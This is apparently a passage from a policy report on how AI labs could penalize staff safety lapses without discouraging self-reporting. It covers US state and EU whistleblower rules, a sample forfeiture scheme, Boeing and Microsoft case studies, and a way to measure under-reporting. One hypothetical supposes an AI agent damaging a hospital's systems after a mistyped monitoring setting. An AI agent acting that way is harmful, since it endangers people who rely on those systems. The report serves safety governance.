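| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 | August 2025, enforceable from August 2026 |
| Time to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Ban on retaliation | Yes, mainly for safety staff | None in this law | Yes, mainly for safety staff | Commitment not to retaliate over reports to authorities |
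| Anonymous internal channel | Required | Not required | Required | Channels for raising concerns, with no stated duty to make them anonymous |

New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines critical safety incidents as California does but has no whistleblower section, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* also notes. A lab in New York will have to report such an incident within three days, but an engineer who tells the lab about one will have to rely on other laws for protection. Repeat violations can cost a large developer up to $3 million each.

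Short deadlines also mean that a lab needs its staff to report incidents quickly. The 72 hours start once the company knows enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. An engineer who takes a week to decide whether to admit her part in an incident may use up the time the lab needed to investigate.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* copies most of California's protections, including the anonymous channel and monthly updates. It leaves out California's burden-of-proof rule and gives individuals no right to sue over violations, so an engineer in Illinois would apparently have to sue under the state's separate Whistleblower Act. According to METR, Illinois also amended that law to ban retaliation for good-faith disclosure of any violation of it, without specifying who must receive the disclosure, so it may cover reports to the press.

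OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI have signed the safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which is one way to comply with the AI Act. Under Measure 8.3, signatories commit to promoting a healthy risk culture. METR's examples include letting staff challenge decisions about risk, telling workers every year about the whistleblower policy, and keeping risk management staff "independent and incentivized to correctly estimate risk".

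That last phrase is the closest any of these rules comes to regulating pay. If a risk assessor corrects a rating that overstated a model's safety and then loses part of her bonus for the original error, her colleagues have a reason to defend their own mistakes. That is the opposite of the measure's purpose. But METR describes these practices as examples of how to promote a healthy culture, so a single bad pay decision might not break the commitment. The specific promise against retaliation covers reports to public authorities, so an engineer who tells only her manager may not be protected by it.

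Article 87 of the AI Act gives firmer protection by applying the EU's whistleblower directive to breaches of the act. The directive prohibits retaliation, including wage reductions. It protects people whose employment contracts come under EU law, so an engineer in San Francisco would normally have to rely on California's rules.

### How an internal report can become evidence

When an engineer reports that she skipped a required evaluation, she also documents that her employer broke its own framework. The California attorney general can seek up to $1 million for that violation, and her report may be the best proof of it. In a lawsuit, each side can usually demand relevant documents from the other, even those marked confidential.

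The state laws exempt critical incident reports from public records requests. But California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services may share those reports, and reports from covered employees, with the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies. They must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but that requirement doesn't cover the risk to an employee who admitted a mistake.

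None of the three state laws bars the use of reports in enforcement, as the FAA's rules do for reports to NASA. New York's law also preserves a large developer's right to argue that another person was responsible for the harm. Legislators probably had hackers and customers in mind, but a lab could also use an engineer's written account to blame her.

Some of the rules will lead to more detailed records. EU signatories must give the authorities a root cause analysis and a description of the chain of events, and keep the documentation for at least five years. From 2028, outside auditors in Illinois will check whether each large developer followed its framework. They must have access to all the materials they reasonably need, and their reports must explain any material departure from the rules. The developer must then publish a redacted version of the report. An auditor asking why a lab missed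 an evaluation would very likely want to see the incident report.

After the 2026 incidents, members of Congress complained about how long Anthropic took to discover what had happened. An investigator examining that complaint would need to know who saw what, and when. An investigator examining OpenAI's case would probably request the on-call staff's notes from June among the first documents. The staff presumably wrote them for colleagues who wanted to fix a technical problem.

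Companies can keep some internal investigations confidential by having lawyers run them, but the resulting legal privilege usually belongs to the company. The lab may later waive it in return for lenient treatment, even if the engineer objects. The privilege also doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a prosecutor can ask her about them directly.

The fines in the three state laws fall on companies, and an engineer owes nothing under them for an honest mistake. She is more likely to suffer indirectly, if her employer is fined because of what she wrote and wants someone to blame. A lab can keep a promise never to use her report to cut her pay, even if a court orders it to hand the report over, but it cannot honestly promise that nobody outside the company will ever read it.

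### What labs promise in writing

Labs can give their staff more protection than the law requires, but outsiders can seldom check whether they do. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found in its summer 2025 index that only one of seven companies, OpenAI, had published its full whistleblowing policy. OpenAI did so after the scandal over its exit terms.

The institute still gave OpenAI a lower overall grade (C) than Anthropic (C+), and Google DeepMind a slightly lower one (C−). Those grades cover areas from risk assessment to information sharing, so they are weak evidence of how safe it is to report a mistake at each company. They also predate SB 53, which requires labs to tell covered employees about their rights but doesn't require them to publish their internal policies.

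Even a good whistleblowing policy may not prevent forfeiture, because a ban on retaliation for reporting a lapse can still leave a pay committee free to penalize the lapse itself. An engineer with $1 million at stake needs to know whether the company may use her own report as evidence against her. She also needs to know whether the policy's protections bind the people who administer the equity plan, because a forfeiture clause in her award agreement may take precedence over the staff handbook.

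### Proposals in Congress

Congress could extend these protections nationwide or override the state laws that contain them. The best-known whistleblower proposal, Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, was introduced in 2025 and would ban retaliation against people who report AI security vulnerabilities or violations. In August 2026, Sayidali and colleagues urged Congress to broaden the proposals then under discussion and tailor them to the AI industry.

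A bipartisan House draft from June 2026 would preempt state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, so its special whistleblower protections could disappear if the final wording covered them. California's general whistleblower law, which applies to every industry, would be more likely to survive.

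Congressional interest grew after the summer's incidents. LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes negotiations in September between Senators Amy Klobuchar, Ted Cruz and John Thune over an AI safety bill. Democrats later proposed a framework for catastrophic risks and a draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. None of these proposals is known to have become law by early December 2026.

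The liability draft could affect self-reporting more than a whistleblower law would. If injured people could sue labs more easily, their lawyers would routinely ask for internal incident reports, and labs would have a stronger reason to discourage staff from writing candid ones. Congress could limit that effect by barring voluntary safety reports as evidence of fault, though this would make it harder for injured people to prove what went wrong.

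## Rules that could punish serious lapses and keep reporting safe

The law largely leaves AI labs to decide what happens to the pay of an engineer who reports her own mistake. Six design choices could let a lab penalize serious lapses without making her afraid to report. Each has a drawback and can fail, and several work only in combination.

### Penalize conduct, not incidents

The lab bases any forfeiture on what a person did and knew at the time, whether or not harm followed. It also keeps incident counts out of its bonus formulas.

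The aircraft maker Boeing's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) describes a clawback for executives who break a policy or law in a way that compromises product safety. It applies if the violation has led to serious harm or could reasonably be expected to, so the directors can act before an accident. But Boeing's annual bonus score includes the employee injury rate, which gives staff a small reason not to record injuries.

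Judging conduct takes far more work than counting incidents, because reviewers have to establish what someone knew. The approach fails if the lab examines conduct only after something goes wrong, because people who took the same risk and were lucky lose no pay. The lab would also have to review a random sample of work that went well.

### Waive the penalty for prompt self-reports

Staff who report a lapse within a deadline, such as the ten days that American pilots get, lose no pay unless the lapse was reckless or deliberate. The waiver must still apply if the lab later finds the same lapse in its logs. It must also cover dismissal, because an engineer who is dismissed loses all her unvested compensation.

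If a lab penalizes only reckless and deliberate conduct, and also excludes that conduct from the waiver, the waiver covers nothing. The lab needs a middle category, such as knowingly breaking one of a short list of published rules without seeing a serious danger. It can set a moderate forfeiture for these breaches and waive it for people who report them.

Waiving pay penalties for people who report their own breaches weakens deterrence somewhat. An engineer could plan to skip a required test, report it the next day and keep her pay. The lab could exclude planned breaches from the waiver, but it would struggle to prove that a breach was planned. Allowing each person only one waiver for the same kind of breach is cruder but easier to apply.

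### Penalize concealment more than the lapse

A concealment penalty could apply to deleting a log, lying to a reviewer, or knowingly failing to report an event on a published list. The penalty has to be large when a lapse is unlikely to be discovered.

A badly designed concealment penalty discourages late reporting. An engineer who misses the ten-day deadline already faces the penalty, so she has little reason to stop hiding the lapse. The lab can avoid this by dropping the penalty for anyone who reports a lapse before a reviewer asks about it.

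The penalty can also fall on innocent people, because an engineer who never noticed her mistake leaves much the same logs as one who noticed and kept quiet. The lab should therefore have to prove that an engineer knew about her mistake before penalizing her, although many people who did hide something will then escape the penalty.

### Keep reports away from pay decisions

A firewall stops the people who decide pay from seeing or using reports. The FAA's terms for airline reporting programs are a model. With limited exceptions, they let a company base discipline only on evidence it obtained independently of the report. At a lab, reports would go to a safety team. If the pay panel opened a case based on other evidence, an engineer who had reported the lapse could show the panel a dated receipt for the report and claim the waiver.

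*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) found that few reporting systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals often call for opposite designs. It suggests separate systems may be necessary.

Boeing had not separated investigations from decisions about pay and discipline when an expert panel appointed by the FAA reported on its safety culture in February 2024. Managers with power over salaries, promotions and discipline "might also be tasked with investigative duties", according to the panel's report, as quoted by Aerospace Testing International. Some employees told the panel that they had not received an expected raise after bringing up safety concerns, according to ArcaMax's *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts*. They may have missed the raise for other reasons, but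 their colleagues could easily have concluded that they were denied it for speaking up.

With a firewall, a lab may learn from a report that someone was reckless but be unable to cut their pay. It can still stop a release or withdraw the person's access to a system. The firewall fails if information from a report leaks, for example when a supposedly routine log review starts with the server named in last week's report. To prevent this, the panel could accept log evidence only from searches that the lab had scheduled, or chosen at random, before the report arrived.

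The FAA also lets a review committee reopen a closed report if later evidence shows that the committee should have excluded it. A lab that copies this rule should limit it to reports later found to be untruthful, because otherwise staff would never know when a case was over.

### Reward useful reports

The lab could pay a fixed sum, such as $5,000, when a report leads to a fix. Paying for every report would attract trivial ones, and sorting reports already takes a lot of work. According to Boeing (2026), its ethics office received 4,624 requests for an investigation in the year to October 2025, and only 3,324 contained enough information to investigate. Those were complaints about conduct, but a lab's safety team could expect a similar share of reports to lack enough information.

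A payment also creates a payroll record that identifies the reporter, so an outside administrator should probably pay the reward. The lab should not reward people for reporting breaches they committed knowingly. Even with that rule, someone might leave a fault in place until they could collect the reward for reporting it. And $5,000 means little to an engineer with millions in equity, so the reward may work mainly as a sign that the lab values the time she spent on the report.

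### Penalize executives who ignore reports

The safety team sends each serious report to a named executive, who must reply in writing within, say, two weeks. The executive either orders a fix or accepts the risk and gives reasons. An executive who does not reply, or who dismisses a credible warning without giving reasons, forfeits pay. OpenAI executives reportedly answered a warning about monitoring by citing the release schedule. Under this rule, they would have had to sign a statement accepting the risk.

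Boeing's clawback covers executives who negligently supervise someone else who breaks a safety rule. This gives them a reason to supervise well, but also a reason to hope that nobody reports their staff, since each report is potential evidence against them. A penalty for ignoring reports avoids this problem, because executives who act on the reports they receive aren't penalized.

Executives could get around the rule by discouraging formal reports, or by agreeing to every fix but making only a few. The safety team would therefore have to log the reports itself and check later whether the fixes were made. Lawyers may advise executives to keep their reasons vague, because a signed acceptance of risk would be damaging evidence in a lawsuit.

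### A sample rule

The table combines these choices for someone with a $1 million unvested award. The amounts are illustrative.

| Conduct | Penalty for the lapse | Extra penalty for concealment | Effect of reporting within ten days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest error, or a shortcut where the rule was unworkable | None | $200,000 | No penalty, and $5,000 for an honest error if the report leads to a fix |
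| Knowing breach of a listed, workable rule | $100,000 | $200,000 | No penalty |
| Reckless conduct | $400,000 | $500,000 | No concealment penalty, and the panel cannot use the report |
| Falsifying a safety result | $400,000 | $500,000, because the act is itself concealment | No concealment penalty, but the panel can use the report |

People who report late, though before a reviewer asks, lose the waiver but avoid the concealment penalty. A panel with an outside member and an expert peer decides each case. Cancelled pay goes to charity, so the company gains nothing from a finding of guilt. An executive who ignores a report forfeits $250,000.

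The next table applies the rule to the earlier invented cases. The last column assumes that the chance of detection is 5% and that the lab can prove concealment.

| Lapse | Outcome if reported in time | Outcome if hidden and discovered | Average cost of silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineer mistypes a setting and switches off a monitor | Gains $5,000 | Loses $200,000 | $10,000 |
| Team skips an evaluation that the schedule left no time for | No loss | Each loses $200,000 | $10,000 |
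| Team skips an evaluation it had time for | No loss | Each loses $300,000 | $15,000 |
| Researcher changes a failing score to a pass | Loses $400,000 | Loses $900,000 | $45,000 |

In the first three cases, staff are better off reporting. They might still fear that the panel will misjudge them, but the firewall greatly reduces that risk. Suppose the engineer who mistyped the setting thinks there is a 10% chance that the panel would call her reckless. If the panel could use her report, reporting would cost her $40,000 on average, while staying silent would cost her only $13,500. With the firewall, she risks a penalty only if the lab also finds independent evidence, so reporting costs her $2,000 on average.

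The firewall gives even reckless people a reason to report. A team leader who released a model despite a warning would lose $400,000 if the lab found independent evidence, or $900,000 if he had also hidden what he did. With a 5% chance of being caught, his expected loss is $20,000 if he reports and $45,000 if he stays silent. But if he thinks reporting would raise that chance above about 11%, because colleagues talk, he will stay silent.

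The rule works worst for the researcher who altered the score. He would confess only if he thought his chance of being caught was above 44%. A lab has good reason to want this confession more than any other, because it may be about to release a dangerous model based on a false result. The lab could get the confession by charging less than $45,000 to anyone who confesses before the release. Silence costs $45,000 on average, so a charge of exactly that amount would not weaken deterrence. The objection is that colleagues would see a proven cheat keep more than 95% of the award.

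### How the rule could fail

Some people will report only when they expect the lab to find out. Suppose an engineer skips an evaluation and hears two months later about a planned log review that has a 60% chance of exposing her. Reporting late would cost her $60,000 on average and staying silent would cost $180,000, so she reports, though reporting on time would have cost her nothing. Someone who hears about the review and reports within ten days of the lapse still gets the full waiver. The lab loses little by granting it, because the report will explain things that aren't in the logs.

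In a team of four, colleagues will often guess who filed a report, and the firewall does not stop a manager from giving a suspected reporter a smaller raise. Patient Safety Learning's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review* (2024) summarizes a finding that Boeing had restructured the unit whose members certify aircraft on the FAA's behalf, but managers could still retaliate through salaries and furlough rankings. A lab could have an outsider compare reporters' raises each year with those of similar colleagues, though with only 20 or 30 reporters, the comparison would detect only a large gap.

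The lab might also change its promises while an award is still vesting. To prevent this, it could write the waiver into each award agreement, require the employee's consent to any change, and judge every report under the terms in force when it was filed. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes giving outside auditors access to a lab's governance records and staff interviews. Auditors could then check whether pay cuts had followed reports. Some engineers will still not be reassured by a promise they can enforce only by suing their employer.

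The rule would be hardest to defend if an honest error caused serious harm. If the mistyped setting let an AI agent damage a hospital's systems, the engineer would lose nothing, and many people outside the lab would find that outrageous. It still seems better to keep the waiver and move her to other work if necessary. If the lab withdrew protection after serious harm, as NASA's program does after accidents, she might not know whether she was protected in the first hour, when a report is most useful, because she may not yet know whether her mistake has caused harm. The lab should also ask whether an executive had ignored an earlier report that the software accepted wrong values.

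Competitors can also undo a penalty by reimbursing the person they hire. When Boeing hired a new finance chief in 2025, it paid him $7 million in cash to offset shares that his previous employer had clawed back. Boeing gives no sign that the clawback involved a safety lapse. An AI lab could likewise reimburse a researcher it wanted to hire for a $400,000 forfeiture.

### What happened at Boeing and Microsoft

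Boeing has combined safety-linked pay with an employee reporting program for longer than most companies. After two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019, Boeing opened a confidential reporting portal called Speak Up and added the safety clawback. The FAA's panel calculated that product safety determined only about 4% of the 2022 executive bonus.

Since 2025, progress on safety and on meeting program milestones has made up 20% of a single company-wide score, which sets bonuses for more than 100,000 employees. Financial results make up the other 80%. Someone with a $10,000 target bonus would lose $2,000 if the company scored zero on the safety and milestones part instead of meeting its goals. The 2025 bonus paid 131% of target.

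Boeing executives have lost more pay through the financial effects of an accident than they could have through the safety score. In January 2024 a panel covering an unused door opening blew off a 737 in flight, and Boeing then had to slow production. Performance shares that executives had received in 2023 later paid out nothing because cash flow missed its target. Boeing blamed the shortfall mainly on the slowdown, a strike and trouble with development programs. Its directors don't have to disclose when they use the safety clawback, so outsiders can't tell how often they use it.

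Boeing says that reports through Speak Up nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2025, and it takes this as a sign of growing trust. The rise suggests that a small, shared bonus need not suppress reporting. But the accident had also made people more alert to defects, and Boeing had strengthened confidentiality and begun to keep reporters informed about their cases, all of which could help explain the rise. In April 2024 Boeing cited a 500% increase in a year, but many employees had told the FAA's panel, which finished its work that February, that they doubted they could report anonymously. Fear may have eased since then, but a rise in reports does not prove that it has. Boeing can also reduce an individual's bonus for poor performance or misconduct, but it scored all of its named top executives at target for 2025, so its experience is weak evidence about the effects of forfeiture.

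Microsoft tied pay to security after a US government review criticized the company over a 2023 intrusion. From July 2024, cybersecurity counted for one-third of each senior leader's individual performance evaluation for the annual bonus, according to HR Brew's *Why Microsoft is tying performance and compensation to cybersecurity efforts* (2024). ITPro's *Microsoft was slammed for its lax cyber security practices* reports that the board's compensation committee makes the assessment and considers an independent third party's opinion.

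Microsoft also made security part of ordinary employees' performance reviews. Employees have to describe what they did to improve it, so they have less reason to hide incidents than if they were judged on how few incidents they had.

The sums at stake for executives look small. In the first year under these terms, chief executive Satya Nadella received $96.5 million, including a $9.5 million cash incentive, according to Windows Central. Even if his individual evaluation had decided that whole incentive, one-third of it would be about $3.2 million, or 3% of his total pay. His pay fell to $90.6 million the following year, but *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the drop to weaker Xbox revenue.

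Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three security objectives that have reached their target, three that are close and twelve with significant progress. These ratings are the company's own, and the program began before Microsoft changed executive pay. The report gives no figures on how often staff report security problems, so its results cannot show whether the pay terms made people more or less candid.

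### The case for no pay penalties on ordinary staff

Some critics of punishment, including Sidney Dekker, would abolish financial penalties after incidents. The FAA comes close to this for accepted reports in airline programs, where it wants to resolve problems through "corrective action rather than through punishment or discipline". On this view, a lab should retrain people, fix its systems and dismiss the few who falsify results, but never fine anyone below the executive level.

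This position has the large advantage of being simple. An engineer can understand and remember "we do not cut pay for safety lapses", while under the sample rule she would have to estimate how a panel would classify her conduct. Most lapses would also fall in the rule's first row, where the conduct itself carries no penalty anyway.

A lab can replace much of the penalty for concealment with a reward for reporting. If the lab detects 5% of concealed incidents, a $200,000 penalty raises the average cost of staying silent by $10,000. A $10,000 payment for reporting gives the same incentive and cannot punish an innocent person. A thousand such payments a year would cost $10 million, a small amount compared with Anthropic's employee costs, which reached $1.7 billion in a single quarter. The lab would need safeguards against invented near misses, and it would make little sense to pay people for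 reporting rules they had broken on purpose.

The case against pay cuts is weaker for deliberate conduct. If a lab's only response to falsification is dismissal, an employee with $10 million in unvested pay loses ten times as much as a colleague with $1 million for the same act. A promise never to cut pay also gives employees little protection unless the lab limits dismissals.

The arguments against penalizing slips and customary shortcuts seem stronger than the arguments for it. A cautious lab could start by rewarding useful reports and penalizing only falsification and executives who ignore warnings. It could add the other penalties later if it found staff were still hiding serious lapses.

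### Testing whether the rule silences staff

The Air Current reports that the FAA's panel criticized Boeing because the company "did not produce quantifiable measures" of whether its safety initiatives worked. An AI lab could measure the share of incidents caught by its automated monitors that staff had also reported, and compare that share before and after it introduces the rule.

Suppose the monitors catch 200 incidents in the six months before the rule, and staff had reported 80 of them, or 40%. In the six months after, the monitors catch 150, and staff had reported 45, or 30%. Meanwhile, total staff reports fall from 500 to 360. If those rates hold for all incidents, there were about 1,250 incidents before the rule and about 1,200 after it. Reports fell by 28% but incidents fell by only 4%, so most of the drop in reports came from staff reporting a smaller share of incidents.

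Even that result would be uncertain, because with so few incidents the true drop in the reporting rate could plausibly be anything from almost zero to 20 percentage points. To have a good chance of detecting a five-point drop, the lab would need to catch about 1,500 incidents in each period.

Wei and Heim describe a similar aviation study, which estimated that 91% of aircraft collisions with wildlife reached the FAA's reporting systems. But pilots have little reason to hide a bird strike, so a lab should expect its staff to report a smaller share of their own mistakes.

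Several biases could mislead the lab:

- **Visible lapses:** If the rule silences staff only about lapses that leave no trace, the measured rate will not change at all.
- **Reports after an alert:** An engineer who learns that a monitor has flagged her work may then file a report. The lab should count only reports filed before the alert.
- **Better monitors:** A new monitor may catch subtle faults that no employee noticed, which lowers the rate even if nobody is afraid. The lab should run the same version over both periods' logs.
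- **Searches prompted by reports:** If the lab searches hardest where staff have already reported a problem, the monitors will find those incidents more often, and the rate will look too high.
- **Other events:** A controversial dismissal or a rushed launch could change reporting at the same time as the rule. The lab could introduce the rule in half its teams first and compare them with the rest.

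An anonymous survey would help reveal lapses that monitors miss, although people may not admit to hiding something even anonymously. The lab should decide before the test how large a drop in reporting would make it suspend the penalties, because executives who have just defended a new rule will be tempted to explain away a bad result.
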